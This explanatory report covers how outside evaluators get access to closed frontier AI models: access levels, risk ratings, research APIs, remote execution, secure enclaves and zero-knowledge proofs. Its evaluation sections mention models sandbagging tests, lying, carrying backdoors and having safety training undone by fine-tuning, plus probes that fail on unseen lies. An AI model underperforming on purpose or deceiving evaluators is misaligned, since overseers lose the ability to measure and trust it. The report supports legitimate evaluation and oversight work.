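# Tools for outside testing of AI systems: will companies supply them, or is public provision needed?

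## What does an outside evaluator need in order to test an AI system?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and many now let outsiders test them too. The outsiders include research organisations such as METR, which measures how far a model can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. Some governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

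Developers of closed commercial models keep them on their own servers and show customers only the outputs, but some of the most informative tests require access to a model's internals. Someone has to supply tools that give outside testers this access without handing over the model. Whether companies will do so unprompted or states will have to depends on three separate questions: whether the tools exist, whether developers let outsiders use them, and who pays.

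A *developer* is a company that builds and controls an AI model. An *outside evaluator* is a person or organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including the interface, safety filters and data connections. One model can be used in many systems with quite different risks. A *closed model* is one whose weights, the learned numbers that define it, the developer does not publish. Outsiders reach it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, so the access problem mostly concerns closed models.

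An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. An auditor may test models but might also interview staff or read governance records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures some property of a model or of the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

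An *access tool* is software, hardware or a facility that lets an outside evaluator test a system while limiting what either side can see or take. The developer needs these limits to protect the model and its users' data, and the evaluator needs them to stop the developer from seeing the test questions and preparing the model for them.

### Depth of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With *black-box* access, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. *White-box* access is full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (the values of the network's inner units as it processes an input), its gradients (how much a result would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly) and the freedom to retrain it. *Black-Box Access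 is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added *outside-the-box* access, which covers material surrounding the model, namely training data, code, documentation and the findings of the developer's own tests.

Writers do not yet use "grey-box" and "white-box" consistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as white-box, while *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the simpler form as grey-box. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "grey-box" alone exactly what an evaluator could do.

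The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues try to fix this by defining three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine depth of model access with information about the model and time to do the work.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
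|---|---|---|---|
| Below AL1 | The public product, with its safeguards on | Whatever the developer publishes | After release only |
| AL1 | Queries before release; a version without refusals; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off; versions from earlier in training | Topics in and out of the training data; standing instructions to the model; safeguards and their measured performance; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
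| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus settings for tools and data connections and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines and direct access to the filters | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

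Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading of the Code, which they admit is open to interpretation, and they relied only on what companies had made public. They think developers can already achieve AL2. When they wrote, practice fell short most clearly in the time column. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

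A developer can also mix levels, for example by giving an evaluator AL2 access to the model and AL1 information about it. But one kind of access does not simply replace another. An evaluator who has read the entire training set may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that would show up in the model's internals.

### One question at each level

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone with no laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. She starts with the public interface, where the model refuses to answer or a filter, a separate program that screens prompts and replies, blocks the answer. She learns that the safeguards held against the phrasings she tried, but almost nothing about what the model could do without them, because a refusal looks much the same whether or not the model could have given a competent answer.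 Limits on customers' queries may also keep her sample too small for statistical analysis. And because the model is already on sale, she would discover any dangerous capability only after customers had access to it.

At AL1, the developer gives the evaluator a version of the model before release that never went through refusal training, and lets her switch the filters off. The model now answers her questions, and she can have specialists grade the answers. Its written reasoning helps her tell whether a poor answer shows the limit of its ability or an attempt to avoid the topic. She can also switch the filters back on to measure how much protection they add. The developer tells her which dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) were in the training data, which gives her some idea of what to test. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about her own methods. If the model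 does badly, she may have prompted it poorly, or it may have a dormant ability that a little extra training would bring out.

AL2 lets her try that by fine-tuning the model on relevant examples and asking again. If its performance jumps, the AL1 test understated what somebody who fine-tunes or steals the model could get from it. This is a realistic worry. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

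Word probabilities help an evaluator measure how likely rare answers are. If a model gets a critical step right once in a hundred tries on average, the chance that she never sees the right answer in a hundred independent tries is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If the step has a short, fixed answer, she can calculate its probability directly from the word probabilities, without sampling. If fine-tuning changes nothing, she cannot tell from the model's answers alone whether her examples were poor or the model is *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on a test when it could do better.

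At AL3 she can look for sandbagging in the activations. She trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, on known cases of underperformance, then checks whether it flags the model she is testing. She can use gradients to search for inputs that produce the dangerous answer, instead of guessing, or alter the activations directly and observe the output. She can also target the behaviour she suspects during fine-tuning by writing her own loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error in training. She also reads the developer's full internal reports to check whether its tests missed something.

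White-box access provides the strongest evidence of the three levels, but not proof, since a search that finds nothing may have been the wrong search. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

### Why outputs alone fall short

The argument for giving evaluators access to more than a model's outputs comes largely from Casper and colleagues. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and some limited documentation. Their central point is that a finite set of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none does, because a model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try.

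One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An evaluator with black-box access can compare the replies that conservative and liberal users get, and report that she found no difference. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also test whether a classifier that reads the activations can tell conservative from liberal users. If it cannot, that is much better evidence than similar replies that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

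Some of their other objections to black-box tests are more practical. These tests evaluate the model together with its filters, so a reassuring result may be due entirely to a filter that an attacker will get around. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those and leave the underlying flaw in place. Casper and colleagues also note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed as white-box attacks on open models and then worked on the closed ones. This shows how powerful white-box methods are, but it also means that an evaluator with only API access can get some of their benefit by developing attacks on open models.

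In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. It carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access, works whatever the model's internal design, and shows how the system would behave in use. They leave open which contexts call for more. Casper and colleagues don't call black-box tests worthless either. The disagreement is over whether evaluators should have to justify wanting more access or developers should have to justify giving less.

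In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access each network had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smaller auditor networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access is unsurprising, because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs.

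Another task was to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Success depended on how much access the auditors had. Those who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. This weakens the claim that black-box tests show how a system behaves in use, because the claim holds only if the developer ran the query on the system being tested.

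In the last task, auditors tried to spot lies by four open-weight language models. The score is the chance that an auditor rates a random lie as more suspect than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork. Auditors scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one inner layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that same layer. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. The average for auditors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that they had not seen in training.

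None of these tasks measures a dangerous capability, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny, so the figures do not apply to the virus example. Still, the fall to 0.67 is a warning that a sandbagging probe at AL3 could fail in the same way. The work also shows that evaluators need queries and computing power as well as access, and that for some audits more of these can make up for less access.

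*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on protocols, scope or what should happen to the results. For now, developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. Most outside evaluators have also been unable to see the live internal systems in which developers use their own models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

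### Four classes of tool

Deeper access exposes a developer to leaks and theft, so it needs tools that contain the risk. They fall into four classes.

*Interfaces* let an evaluator send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The simplest is the ordinary customer API. A research API gives vetted evaluators more functions, such as fine-tuning or word probabilities. The most permissive version that Casper and colleagues describe lets evaluators run any white-box procedure through the interface but prevents them from copying the weights.

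*Secure environments* are physical or digital places where an evaluator has close access to the model, with controls on what can leave. Examples include a guarded room at the developer's offices and a secure enclave, which is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

*Test-running software* carries out the evaluator's tests and records the results. It matters most in remote execution, where the evaluator sends code to the developer's machines and receives only approved results. Casper and colleagues describe one such scheme, in which the evaluator gets a mock model and mock data, develops the test on them, and then submits it to run on the real ones.

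*Tools that prove results* guard against dishonest answers. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to show that a stated model produced a stated score. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which code is running in an enclave, serves a similar purpose but requires less mathematics and more trust in the chip maker.

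Products often combine classes. For example, an enclave that issues attestations belongs to two. The existence of a design is also little evidence that it is used. The Singapore Consensus notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### Four public roles

Governments can act on this gap in four ways, and a government that takes on one of them need not take on the rest.

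One approach is a mandate, which is a legal duty to be audited, to commission tests or to give access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. A duty of this kind can create demand for access tools without putting public money into them.

*Standard-setting* means deciding what counts as a proper audit, a qualified auditor or adequate access. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US board that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

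*Funding* means paying for research, for tools or for evaluators' use of those tools. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and AI developers to pay for research and trials that would make the most demanding audits feasible. The main argument for public money is that a market left alone may supply too few tools.

In the remaining role, *building or running*, a public body develops a tool, operates a facility or does the testing itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. A state can also fund a tool without building or running it, for example by paying a private firm to build a secure testing environment. *Public provision* means supply that the state pays for, whoever builds and runs the tool.

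## How can outsiders test a closed model without being able to copy it?

Developers hesitate to give evaluators access to a model's weights mainly because anyone who obtains the weights has a copy of the model, without having paid the tens of millions of dollars it may have cost to train. Evaluators also worry that a developer who sees their test questions can train the next model on them, which would make a good score mean very little.

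*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this conflict using two sets for each side. The private set contains things that side knows and wants to keep from the other, and the required set contains things it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists if the developer's private set overlaps with the evaluator's required set, meaning that the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide. The sets can include assurances as well as facts, such as an assurance that the model under test is the one on sale.

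### What each side wants to hide

Besides the weights, a developer usually wants to hide the model's architecture, training methods and safeguards. Design details are worth money to a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Training data may contain personal information that the developer has no right to pass on. Other motives are less respectable, since secrecy about the data makes copyright claims harder to bring, and secrecy about versions would let a developer submit one model for testing and sell another.

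An evaluator wants to hide her questions, and sometimes her methods and scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk of cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the conditions of the official test and changed how the emissions controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

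Developers want to know that evaluators are staying within agreed limits, but the obvious way to check is to watch what they do, which exposes the tests. Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning their queries won't be stored, but an evaluator has no clear way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore kept their fully private puzzles away from OpenAI's o3 model and tested it on a "semi-private" set whose leak would do less harm.

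Developers may be able to improve outside tests if they are allowed to watch. After METR (then called ARC) tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that benefit from deeper access and better information, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. Keeping tests secret from the developer probably matters most when an evaluator plans to reuse the questions, and least in a one-off search for flaws.

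### Which kinds of access carry the most risk?

Hurel and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to rank the risks to developers. They led a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google, which has closed models to protect, supported the project.

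They sort the risks into seven categories. *Model theft* is getting a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation (training an imitation on the model's answers). *Capability reconstruction* is learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. *Model manipulation* is altering the model itself, and *safety bypass* is getting round its safeguards without altering it. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the work ends. They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

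The resulting access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. A dash marks combinations the taskforce considered not applicable.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
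|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
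| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Write access, the ability to change a model's internals, ranks as the most dangerous, with four high ratings. A jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training) doesn't change the model, and its effect ends with the session, whereas someone who can change the weights can remove the safety training or plant a backdoor for every later user. This reasoning applies best when the evaluator works on the same copy that customers use. Much of the danger goes away if she fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, and Hurel and colleagues include sandboxed (isolated) fine-tuning among their safeguards.

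Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive". They describe some of the threats as hypothetical, and most of the incidents they use as illustrations did not involve outside evaluation. The closest is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, when the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network after Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers. But Meta had given those researchers the weights, and access tools are meant to avoid doing that. Some of the summary judgements also seem inconsistent with the table. Hurel and colleagues place queries among the least risky kinds of access overall, yet queries have a high rating for safety bypass, while configuration has no high ratings.

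The list of safeguards includes isolated environments that nothing can leave, credentials that expire automatically, security screening of evaluators, and contracts that require them to destroy data afterwards. Developers are responsible for the technical measures and share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones. Two of the measures, reviewing session logs and looking for suspicious patterns in queries, would show the developer what the evaluator is testing. None of the seven risk categories covers a developer who trains on an evaluator's questions, so the matrix addresses only the developer's side of the mutual privacy problem.

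### A research API with tiers of trust

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers to find out which functions a research API should offer beyond those customers get.

In Bucknall and Trager's scheme, a researcher proposes a specific project, and a board independent of the company's research weighs its benefits against its risks. If the board approves, the researcher gets the least access the project requires. The more sensitive functions go only to people who have established more trust, perhaps by signing confidentiality agreements or showing that their computer security is sound. Bucknall and Trager leave open who qualifies for each level of access and who counts as a researcher.

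The API would offer word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and fine-tuning. It would keep old model versions available so that others could repeat an experiment. It would also include families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that a researcher could see at what size an ability appears. Trusted users would also get information about the training data and process.

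Bucknall and Trager left out any way to inspect or change weights and activations, because these are so sensitive and the methods that use them were immature in 2023. That excludes most work on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. It would also exclude the probe for sandbagging that an evaluator could run at AL3. One of their interviewees thought a researcher could map where in a model some process happens without seeing the underlying numbers, but another objected that such a map would still reveal much of the architecture.

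This arrangement protects the model fairly well, but not perfectly. Word probabilities can reveal hidden details of a model, such as the width of its internal layers, and anyone can use plain answers to train another model to imitate it (distillation). Bucknall and Trager warn that if an API offered comprehensive access to activations, a user could approximate the weights without much difficulty. To deal with leaks from word probabilities, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne suggest legal agreements, and perhaps software that detects the systematic querying such attacks need.

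The evaluator's tests have almost no protection, because every question passes through the developer's servers. She has to trust the developer not to keep the questions and to answer them with the model it claims to be running. A version number would let her refer to the model precisely without revealing anything else about it, but it wouldn't prove that the developer used that version.

The developer bears most of the cost, which includes computing power, security engineering and staff to vet applicants. Bucknall and Trager expect that strong security could slow the commercial API if research access ran on the same systems, which is a reason to build a separate service. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent researchers from publishing results that depend on what they learned.

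### Supervised work on the developer's premises

Evaluators can get closer access to a model by working at the developer's site. Typically, the developer screens the visitors, gives them a machine on a closed network, records what they do and checks anything they want to take away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this format for general-purpose AI (GPAI) because the developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data and can supervise the work directly.

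In principle, evaluators can run more tests on the developer's site than under any other arrangement. If the developer allows it, they can read activations, compute gradients and change their plan when they find something odd. In practice, a long investigation by a large team is awkward to run in somebody else's building, and the site may lack specialist equipment.

Tlaie and Farrell nevertheless describe on-site evaluation as "currently unfeasible" because of international obstacles. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, and states may suspect foreign evaluators of espionage. These are good reasons not to expect a worldwide inspection system soon, but they matter much less when a company invites evaluators from its own country. In the meantime, Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits, including by foreign evaluators.

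When outsiders test a model on the developer's premises, the model stays there, but they can remember what they have seen. The developer therefore relies on their discretion and on contracts. Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and time limits, a written scope of work, and training in handling confidential material, so long as none of this weakens protection for whistleblowers.

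Evaluators have much the same privacy problem as with an API, because their tests run on the developer's machines. An evaluator with secret questions about weapons may therefore decide not to bring them. Most of the expense is people's time for travel, supervision and legal work, and it recurs with every visit. Beers and Toner (2025) say in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that arrangements needing long legal agreements and secure rooms are hard to scale for that reason.

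### Remote execution: sending the test to the model

Remote testing scales better but gives attackers more targets. Tlaie and Farrell plot the threats by how much skill and intent each requires. At one extreme, somebody accidentally posts an access key in public, which takes neither. At the other, a state intelligence service breaks into the evaluation system to steal the weights.

Remote execution reduces what there is to steal, because only an answer goes back to the evaluator. The best-known tools for it come from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Its main product, PySyft, is an open-source library for the programming language Python. OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities*, a submission to the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the procedure:

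1. The company puts its AI system on a secure server with a specialised interface.
2. Third parties can add relevant data of their own, also securely.
3. The evaluator writes and debugs her test on mock data, which has the same form as the real data but none of its content.
4. The approved test runs on the real system and the real data.
5. The evaluator receives the answers to her specific questions and nothing else.

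The second step allows some tests that access to a model alone would not. OpenMined gives the example of a film recommendation system that disturbs its users' sleep. The company that runs it has no sleep data, and the company behind a sleep-tracking app does not want to publish its own. An evaluator could compare the two companies' data without seeing either set.

In 2023, OpenMined tried a simple version with Dailymotion, a French video platform, as part of a project by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm promotes sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded each video's title and tags onto a secure server, along with data on how strongly the algorithm recommended it, and gave the researchers mock data to work with. The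 researchers submitted their code with an explanation of what it would do, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. According to Beers and Toner, the set-up avoided the need for extensive legal review, and OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn.

The researchers answered a real question about a commercial system without seeing the data. But they analysed records of what an algorithm had already done, whereas most tests of dangerous capabilities require testers to put their own inputs to a model. The pilot is therefore better evidence that this approach works for studying usage logs than for testing a frontier model.

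The developer's raw data and weights stay hidden as long as its reviewers catch any code that would smuggle data out inside an innocent-looking result. Even results from harmless code can reveal some information about the data. *Differential privacy*, a technique that adds a calculated amount of random noise to results, limits what anyone can infer from them about a single record. The developer sees the evaluator's code because it has to read the code before approving it. The evaluator must also trust the developer to run the code on the real system with complete records. When Beers and Toner wrote, OpenMined was developing ways to keep researchers' code private. Beers and Toner expected that later versions might detect a developer who deleted logs or swapped models.

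The software is free, so the main expenses are computing power and the time of the developer's reviewers. This arrangement hinders exploratory work most. An evaluator who sees a surprising result can't just look at the cases behind it. She has to write new code and ask for approval again, and she can't use mock data to find oddities that exist only in the real data.

### A secure enclave with attestation

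A neutral intermediary can hide the tests from the developer as well as the model from the testers. It sees both the model and the questions, and gives each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that this requires no new technology. However, the developer must give up some control, and both sides must trust the same organisation. A secure enclave is a piece of hardware that can do the intermediary's job.

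Encrypted memory keeps an enclave's contents hidden even from the owner of the machine. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around this, in which *hashes* play a central part. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The procedure works as follows:

1. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect and creates a pair of cryptographic keys. Other people use the public key to send it secrets, and only the enclave has the private key that unlocks them.
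2. The hardware signs an attestation containing hashes of the running software and the enclave's public key. The developer and the evaluator check that the software is the version they expected and that the signature belongs to the hardware vendor.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her test code and questions.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in an isolated compartment, which stops hostile code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. It puts out a single overall result.
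5. The hardware signs a further attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The attestation goes into a public log.

A customer can later check that the hash of the model answering her matches the one in the log. This would catch a developer who submits one model for testing and sells another, but only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves.

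OpenMined ran an earlier trial of the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the institute supplied biology questions from a public dataset, so neither the model nor the questions were secret. Each side could veto any computation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code that both had approved. Once the model and the questions were in place, the test took less than two hours. The privacy was incomplete, since Anthropic could read the evaluation code and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, the set-up revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

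Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect what each side puts in, but wrote that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Schnabl and colleagues ran a model of that size, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, in enclaves rented from Amazon's cloud service. These enclaves had limited memory and ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that normally run language models. To make the model fit, they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the 16 used in the GPU version they compared it with.

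The enclave produced only 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, against 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours instead of eight minutes and costs $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, at $2.61. So doing without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version on GPUs with enclave features could cut the overhead to about five times, but they left building one to future work.

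Compression also lowered the scores. The model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the GPU version answered 58.9 per cent. The compressed model did about as badly on ordinary processors, so the enclave didn't cause the drop. The signed result still describes a weaker model than the original. In this design, an enclave certifies that the compressed model was made from the full one, but an evaluator would still have to show that the two behave alike. Otherwise a test of dangerous capabilities could understate the danger, since a weakened model may fail at something the full model can do.

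Larger models are harder still. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, GPUs with enclave features could not yet work together as one enclave, so any model too big for a single GPU would have needed compression or some other workaround. They also cite thin documentation and a shortage of easy-to-use software, both of which money and engineers can fix.

Both sides have to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon in this prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, such as inferring secrets from timing and other physical signals. Running the same test on hardware from several vendors makes the result more credible, since a sceptic can choose which attestation to believe. But it also makes secrecy worse, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but for models of this kind it is orders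 of magnitude slower.

Other cryptographic methods also have trouble with scale. *Homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, would suit this problem very well in theory, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models.

Both enclave trials ran fixed sets of questions. The evaluator in the virus example wants specialists to read the model's answers, so she would have difficulty with a system that gives her only an overall score. But each answer she takes out reveals a little more about the model. Tests in which a model uses the internet or outside software would need openings in the enclave, which weaken it. An enclave could in principle also support white-box tests by running code that reads the model's activations, but neither trial attempted one.

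### The distance from pilots to practice

Beers and Toner conclude from OpenMined's pilots that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. This seems fair for studies of usage data, since the Dailymotion researchers did one on a live commercial product. For tests that put a fixed set of questions to a large closed model, their evidence comes only from pilots on GPT-2 and a compressed Llama. Beers and Toner say the basic research is done and what remains is "significant engineering work", which is plausible but a forecast. None of the pilots came close to an open-ended investigation of a frontier model's internals, for which supervised work on site looks more realistic for now.

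In 2025, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne found that evaluators commonly worked through the developer's API with much the same access as customers, sometimes with extras such as higher query limits or fine-tuning. Developers could already give them word probabilities and reliable version numbers without new hardware.

Better engineering also doesn't remove the developer's right to refuse. In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the system's owner could reject any question a researcher proposed. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation as a backstop, so that important research can go ahead even if the owner objects.

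## Can a developer prove test results without opening the model?

An API, an enclave and a supervised visit all require trust in the developer, a chip maker or the visitors. A zero-knowledge proof replaces most of that trust with a mathematical check. Ideally, it shows an outsider that a particular model obtained a particular result and reveals nothing else about the model.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out how to do this for evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later without contacting whoever made it. South and colleagues wanted to prevent two kinds of lie: a developer might claim a score that none of its models achieved, or it might test one model and sell another. Their procedure works as follows:

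1. The developer publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code, usually a hash, that fixes them without revealing them.
2. The developer converts the model's calculations into a circuit, which is a long list of equations. From the circuit it creates a large proving key, for making proofs, and a small verification key, for checking them.
3. It runs the agreed test in the normal way and records the inputs and outputs.
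4. For each answer, it makes a proof that the committed weights turn that input into that output. This step takes by far the most computing power.
5. It publishes the proofs, and anyone with the verification key can check them.

A developer can publish the proofs as a bundle, which takes little computation but reveals every answer. It can instead combine them in one more proof that reveals only the overall score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

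### A model with two weights

A simple model might have two secret weights, 3 and 2. It multiplies one input by 3 and another by 2, adds the results, and passes a test question if the total is more than 7. The developer publishes a hash computed from the weights and a secret random number. If the hash covered only the weights, anyone could find such small weights by hashing every likely pair and comparing each result with the published hash.

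The test question has two inputs, 2 and 1. The model calculates 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and passes. The developer has to prove that it knows two weights and a random number that produce the published hash, and that twice the first weight plus the second is more than 7.

To prove the result, the developer writes the intermediate values (6, 2 and 8) into a grid, along with the equations that connect them. It then encodes the grid as polynomials that satisfy a certain identity only if all the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at most at *d* points, so if the checker tests the identity at one random point from an enormous range, a false calculation will almost certainly fail. The developer has to commit to the polynomials first, and a hash of that commitment determines the point, so the developer can't choose a convenient one. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials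 stop the values at that point from revealing the weights.

The published result can reveal the weights even though the proof hides them. If the developer publishes the total of 8 instead of just a pass, the evaluator knows that twice the first weight plus the second is 8. A second question with inputs 1 and 1 gives a total of 5, so she can work out both weights. This is much harder with billions of weights, but a competitor could still use published answers for distillation. The proofs also reveal the model's general architecture.

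The developer runs the test, so it sees the evaluator's questions. The evaluator can withhold them until the developer has committed to the model's weights, which stops it from training that model on them, but it could still train its next model on them.

*Homomorphic encryption* would hide the questions too. In the example, the evaluator would encrypt the numbers 2 and 1 and send them to the developer. The developer would multiply them by its weights, add the results and return an encrypted 8, which only the evaluator could read. However, South and colleagues point out that this method doesn't produce a publicly checkable proof, so she would have no evidence that the developer used the weights it committed to.

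It is also slow. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes significant overheads for homomorphic encryption and for multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate together without showing each other their data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training one eight-layer image model by multi-party computation, with protection against participants who cheat, could take five petabytes of data traffic, costing $450,000.

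### How much proofs cost

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a 250,000-parameter version of nanoGPT, a small language model. The proving key was 219 gigabytes.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with image classifiers and a film recommender. They put the cost of comparing 1,020 flower photographs with a rights holder's images at $108, and the cost of checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film at up to $10.59. A fuller audit, which retrained the recommender to see what would change, cost $8,456, which they describe as 0.07 per cent of the average cost of a financial audit of a large US company. That comparison makes the cost look low because it sets a small film recommender against a whole corporation.

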